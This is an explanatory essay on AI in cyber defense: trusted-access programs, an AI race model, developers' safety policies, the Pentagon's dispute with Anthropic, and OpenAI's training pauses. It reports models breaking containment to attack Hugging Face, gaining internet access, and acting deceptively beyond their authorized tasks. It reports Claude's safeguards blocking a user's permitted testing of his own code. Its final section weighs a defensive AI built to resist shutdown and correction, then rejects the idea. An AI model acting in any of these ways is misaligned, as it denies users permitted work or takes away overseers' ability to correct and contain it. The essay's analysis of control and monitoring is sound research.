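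Access also depends on a defender's country. Anthropic vets applicants to the Specialized tier with the US government, so a foreign power company needs the approval of a government that isn't accountable to it. Anthropic has said it wants members outside the US, but the export controls on Fable 5 in June showed how quickly the US government can intervene. A defender with a sound application can still lose access because of a dispute between governments.

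Slow approval is the most avoidable of these problems. According to Blanco, Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within a few days, while Red Team applications take a few weeks. A company that applies after it discovers an intruder may not get an answer until the attack is over, so it needs to apply in advance.

Verification can be quick. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes how a filter interrupted his work on a Saturday and switched it to a weaker model. He went through verification the same day. He also explains that the filters scan everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a defender can trigger one without typing anything suspicious.

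Many people who do occasional security work won't think of applying for an exception. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a software engineer who asked Claude in November to look for simple flaws in his own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, then its safeguards stopped the work and referred him to the program for exceptions. He finished with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows people to test systems they own, so the safeguards blocked work that the company permits. This is one person's account, but the work was ordinary maintenance, which society wants programmers to do far more of.

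### Stolen accounts and insiders

Admitting more defenders to a scheme makes it harder to keep safe, because every approved account is a target for thieves. If each member organization had a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. The real chance could be higher or lower.

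Providers have made it harder to steal defenders' access. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys since September, so a stolen password alone isn't enough. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through its programming interface must come from approved networks. Both measures help less against an intruder who already controls an approved user's computer.

An identity check also doesn't reveal what a real professional will do later. Two Americans who worked in ransomware response pleaded guilty in 2025 to taking part in ransomware attacks. A check of their jobs would probably have approved them. Monitoring is better suited to this problem because it covers what people do after they are approved.

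LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's program as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in exchange for models without filters. This monitoring creates a risk for defenders because the records may contain a client's unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to a thief or a rival. Anthropic has promised an option that keeps this data in the customer's own cloud.

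OpenAI faced the same worry in the autumn, when it told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some members feared that their work would train a competitor. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told CyberScoop that members could still refuse to let the company train on their data, and that it wanted the data only to prevent abuse. Members have to trust the company on this. Because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell security tools, some of the firms whose access they control may be their competitors.

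### Running a model under the defender's own rules

A defender who runs an open-weight model doesn't need anyone's approval. David Bianco of Cisco Talos argued for this independence in August 2026, calling it "operational sovereignty." He meant that defenders should control the AI they rely on, so that another company's policy can't halt their work. Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 is the best example for his argument. Cisco sells security products and is one of the companies that can build OpenAI's models into them, so it has a commercial interest in how defenders solve this problem.

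A defender that doesn't depend on a provider can still limit its AI. A hospital could let its model read logs and draft commands, give it no network connection, and have staff run each command. Even if the model never refused a request, it couldn't access a patient monitor itself. These rules limit what the AI can do rather than what it will discuss, and the hospital can adjust them to its own equipment.

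The hospital would then have to do the provider's job of building the barriers, checking that they hold, and noticing if an employee misuses the model. OpenAI has far more expertise than most hospitals, and it still failed at containment in July. An open-weight model also lacks the scope training that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, unless its developer has done something similar.

The open models' lag hardly matters for reading a log, but it could make a defender miss a subtle flaw in an operating system that an attacker then finds. A defender could sensibly use a hosted model for the hardest work and a private one for emergencies and confidential data. The private model would also keep working if the hosted model's provider changed its rules or went offline.

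### What every defender gets, every attacker gets

The best argument against releasing open models for defense is that attackers can use them too. Publishing a model like GPT-6 Cyber would help the engineer in Cornelißen's story and the freelance tester whom Anthropic turns away. It would also give every ransomware gang a tool for writing Linux exploits, and nobody could take it back.

The reply applies to developers who publish new open models, and operational sovereignty depends on someone continuing to publish them. It doesn't apply to defenders who use a model that is already public. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, attackers gained nothing, because they could already download it. A defender can therefore justifiably use open models and still think that a particular one should never have been released.

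Attackers and defenders with equal access to a tool may not benefit equally. Control over their own code helps defenders at a large software company much more than those at a clinic running old software that nobody maintains. If the clinic takes six months to install a patch, a tool that finds flaws faster helps the attacker more than the clinic.

In July 2026, Joshua Saxe proposed a middle course of making strong cyber capabilities widely available and monitoring for misuse. On a hosted model, this would remove much of the waiting and paperwork while keeping the provider's ability to ban an attacker. In the earlier example, where a filter flags 2,097 requests and 1,998 are legitimate, the provider could answer them all and investigate the suspicious ones afterwards. Defenders would get their 1,998 answers, but attackers would also get their 99 before the provider investigated.

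Whether monitoring is enough depends on how much harm those 99 answers do. An explanation of some malware adds little to what an attacker can get elsewhere. But a new exploit for a widely used server could cause damage within hours, and Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 took ten days. Monitoring hasn't kept attackers off hosted models so far. Saxe expects it to, which would make such requests rare.

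A provider could let everyone use its hosted model for log analysis and malware study, since refusing these requests mainly hurts defenders. It could limit new exploit-writing abilities to approved users until open-weight models have similar abilities, after which the restriction would protect very little.

With general AI, the same arrangement would depend much more on the provider. A stolen account might give a criminal an AI system capable of planning a takeover or designing a weapon, and canceling the account afterwards might be too late. If small groups could train such systems themselves, trusted access would no longer keep the capability from attackers. It could still give defenders a better system, if the leading companies stayed ahead and chose the right people to trust.

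## Will competition push defenders to weaken their own safeguards?

Competition gives defenders a reason to weaken their safeguards, and in 2026 they responded differently. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development even if its rivals continued, but in the same week it refused a US military demand to lift limits on its models. OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release and twice paused training over safety problems.

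Trusted access only changes who may use a capability. A defender weakens the safeguards themselves if it builds a system that people can't correct, lets the system break the law, or uses it before testing it properly.

### Why racing developers cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

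Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/µ. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous if it wins, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

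s = µ / (e × n),

or at total safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The table shows the chance of disaster in other cases, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 1. At that value, a team can make up for any capability gap by dropping all its precautions.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
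|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and in most cases so does adding teams. Risk falls as µ rises, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners.

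*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) complicates the earlier result about information. It describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race at all if it is high, but hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain. Secrecy may therefore calm rivals who have no agreement but undermine an agreement that each side needs to check.

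*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a company's board would act, but it suggests that defenders who believe they are losing to attackers will be the most tempted to drop their limits.

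### How well the model fits defenders

The model fits companies racing each other better than it fits a bank fighting a gang. In the model, a disaster hurts every team equally, so each has a reason to be careful. A ransomware gang loses little if its software shuts down a hospital. The gang takes few precautions to begin with, and it won't take more just because the bank does.

The model also describes a single, decisive race. A bank faces many attacks and can survive losing to some of them, so it has less reason to take risks to win any one. A contest over general AI might fit the model better, since the winner could prevent anyone else from trying again.

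Enmity is probably higher between defenders and attackers than between companies. A company may not mind much if a competitor builds a safe AI first, but a defender may think an attacker's victory is as bad as an accident with its own AI, or worse. If it is worse, enmity is above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model.

Finally, in the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had won the contest. A defender that drops its safeguards can do harm even if it later loses.

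### When loosening pays

Even without competition, a defender deciding whether to loosen a safeguard has to weigh the attacks this would prevent against the accidents it would cause. Suppose loosening it cuts the yearly chance of a successful attack from 10% to 7%, but adds a 2% chance that the defender's own system causes harm. In the table, a successful attack causes 100 units of harm.

| | Keep the limit | Loosen it |
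|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful attack | 10% | 7% |
| Chance of harm from the defender's own system | 0% | 2% |
| Expected harm if an accident is as bad as an attack | 10 | 9 |
| Expected harm if an accident is twice as bad | 10 | 11 |

Loosening safeguards does more good than harm only if an accident is less than one and a half times as bad as an attack. It is therefore worthwhile if the two are equally bad, but not if an accident is twice as bad.

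The defender may make the wrong choice if outsiders bear much of the harm. Suppose an accident does 200 units of harm, but 150 of them fall on a clinic whose server the defender's system has damaged. A selfish defender counts only its own 50 units, so it expects 8 units of harm from loosening the limit and 10 from keeping it. It therefore loosens the limit, although total expected harm rises to 11.

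*To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, avoids this problem by assuming that developers who skip safety procedures suffer any setback themselves. Courts can make that assumption more realistic by making defenders pay for the damage they cause. But lawsuits come after the harm, and a small company may not be able to pay.

Loosening can also be hard to reverse once attackers adapt. Suppose accidents and attacks are equally bad, and every defender loosens. Attackers then improve until they succeed 10% of the time against loosened defenders and would succeed 13% of the time against restrained ones. Each defender now expects 12 units of harm, 10 from attacks and 2 from accidents, which is worse than the original 10. But a defender that was the only one to restore its limit would expect 13.

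### What the companies promised

Leading AI developers have written safety policies partly to resist competitive pressure to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added language about what they will do if rivals are less careful.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a dangerous model needs, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to:

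- confirm that the risks have really changed
- say publicly that it is making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. If the company is following its own rule, it would have announced any adjustment, and it hasn't announced one.

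The clause makes more sense for some safeguards than for others. If anyone can download a rival's model that writes a certain exploit, OpenAI protects little by making its own models refuse to write it. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make it safer for OpenAI's models to escape from a test. The clause would be easier to defend if it covered only refusals, not containment or human control.

OpenAI's framework may not last in its present form. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. On September 1, OpenAI was still using the existing version to decide that its Astra model needed stronger safeguards.

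Anthropic has gone further. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had promised to stop training any model that reached a certain capability unless it could be certain of safety. It removed that promise on February 24, 2026, and an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

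Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy says that "this situation has not yet arisen." Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because it expected that a pause would let a careless rival overtake it, not because this had already happened.

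The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company can't commit to the second list alone. It also contains promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
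| All competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it passes the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic said in a securities filing amended on November 10 that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The first promise still has little force in a close race, because it applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up. Without that evidence, the company could continue in the situation where the race model predicts the most corner-cutting.

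Some restraints remain. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to risks that other developers create anyway, it must publish a comparison with those developers and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. An April revision also made clear that the company may pause in situations the promises don't cover.

The race model gives Anthropic's argument some support. In the model, only the winner's safety matters, so a careful team that drops out lets a less careful team win. But every team also cuts precautions because it expects the others to, and a believable promise to pause might have made rivals less afraid to take precautions themselves.

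Such a promise from Anthropic is now harder to believe. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, defends it in comments relayed by Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying the specific commitments were a mistake from the start. Even if he is right, rivals have learned that Anthropic can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it looks disadvantageous.

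### The Pentagon's demand

Two days after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to remove two limits on military use of Claude. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, both in its contract and through safeguards in the models. The US Department of Defense was already using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

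The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said Anthropic's terms could endanger troops and that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. DW reports that he also said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do, and the dispute was mainly about who gets to set them.

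*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives different reasons for the two limits. Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle, and argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI isn't reliable enough. He accepted that they might eventually prove critical to national defense, and said the Pentagon had declined his offer to work on their reliability.

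Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry, to force the company to remove the safeguards. He called these threats contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then applied the label under two different laws, and President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The deal shows how quickly a customer can turn to another supplier, though it doesn't by itself show which limits OpenAI accepted.

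Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and blocked the government-wide ban. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling leaves the military free to choose another supplier.

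On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

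The majority's concern is legitimate, because a soldier can't rely on a system that might refuse in the middle of an operation. But the concern is a better argument for clear limits known in advance, or for a different supplier, than for removing the limits. The Pentagon's better argument is that an elected government should decide what its military may do. In the 1999 Israeli interrogation case, for example, only parliament could loosen the limit. Anthropic can answer that it was deciding what to sell, not governing the military.

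The dispute shows that pressure to loosen safeguards can come from a government as well as from a competitor. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it hasn't given in. Few smaller companies could have held out after losing that much.

### Safeguards that got stricter

OpenAI slowed its work several times in the second half of 2026, while competing with Anthropic and Google. In early August it delayed Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its models for that reason.

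Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Under its new rules, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and staff must pause the training run or test if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI could have used that computing power for training, which suggests that speed is not its only concern.

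OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Under the controls that followed, training runs without live internet access and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

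During the second pause, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

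These decisions show that loosening safeguards isn't inevitable, but they were easier than some others would be. A model that deceives its users is a worse product, and one that ignores its assigned task can damage the company that built it, so OpenAI had selfish reasons to hold the model back. A developer has no such reason to keep a limit that protects only outsiders, such as people whose data a government might buy.

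The delays were also short and followed a public embarrassment. The second pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model in November. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes. We don't yet know whether a leading developer would pause for a year while a rival overtook it.

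### A defense that doesn't wait for permission

The most extreme way to loosen a defender's limits would be to build an AI system that defends people on its own judgment and doesn't let anyone stop it. This makes little sense for a bank in 2026, but the case for it is much stronger in a future where general AI is widespread.

An attack by general AI might be over before anyone understood it. Officials can approve some responses in advance, but only to attacks they have anticipated, and a capable attacker would look for one they had missed. Even with time to decide, officials might hesitate to order a drastic response, while the attacker would not hesitate. If one defeat could be permanent, waiting for certainty could be more dangerous than acting without it.

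Attackers could also target the people who control a defensive AI by impersonating them, bribing them, threatening their families or seizing the government they work for. An AI that obeys whoever holds the controls would then serve the attacker. If the AI kept protecting people whatever its operators ordered, these methods would not work, and attackers who knew this would have less reason to try them.

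An independent AI defender works only if it has the right goals. If its goals are wrong, it becomes an attacker with the defender's computers, access and knowledge of everyone's weaknesses, and it would treat people's attempts to correct it as attacks. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed OpenAI's agents to target Hugging Face. OpenAI could shut down the research prototype afterwards, but an independent defender would be built to prevent people from shutting it down.

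Suppose people face a 10% chance of catastrophic defeat if they keep a defensive AI under their control, and a 2% chance if they make it independent and its goals are right. Suppose also that an independent AI with wrong goals would certainly cause a catastrophe, but that people would catch wrong goals in time if they kept control. If there is a 5% chance that the goals are wrong, independence lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 10% to about 7%, but if that chance is 10%, independence raises the total to about 12%. Independence lowers the risk only if people are at least about 92% sure that the goals are right.

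Developers can't be sure enough of a system's behavior to give up control of it. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment," and the shelved Astra model reached a late stage before OpenAI held it back. Most such faults would not cause a catastrophe, but they show that developers still don't reliably get the behavior they want. Keeping a system controllable gives developers time to find mistakes and improve their tests, whereas they would have to get an independent system right the first time.

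A defender can act quickly without giving up control by waiving approval for urgent actions while keeping the ability to stop the system. The remaining danger is that an attacker will gain control of the people who can stop it.

Dividing control among several people reduces that danger. Suppose three officials hold the controls, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of capturing each one. If any one official can stop the defense, the attacker has about a 14% chance of being able to stop it. If two must agree, the chance falls to about 0.7%, but stopping a defense that has gone wrong then takes longer. The defender could let any one official pause the AI for a few minutes and require two to shut it down or change its goals. An attacker who captured one official could still pause the AI, so the length of the pause would have to depend on how much damage an attack could do in that time.
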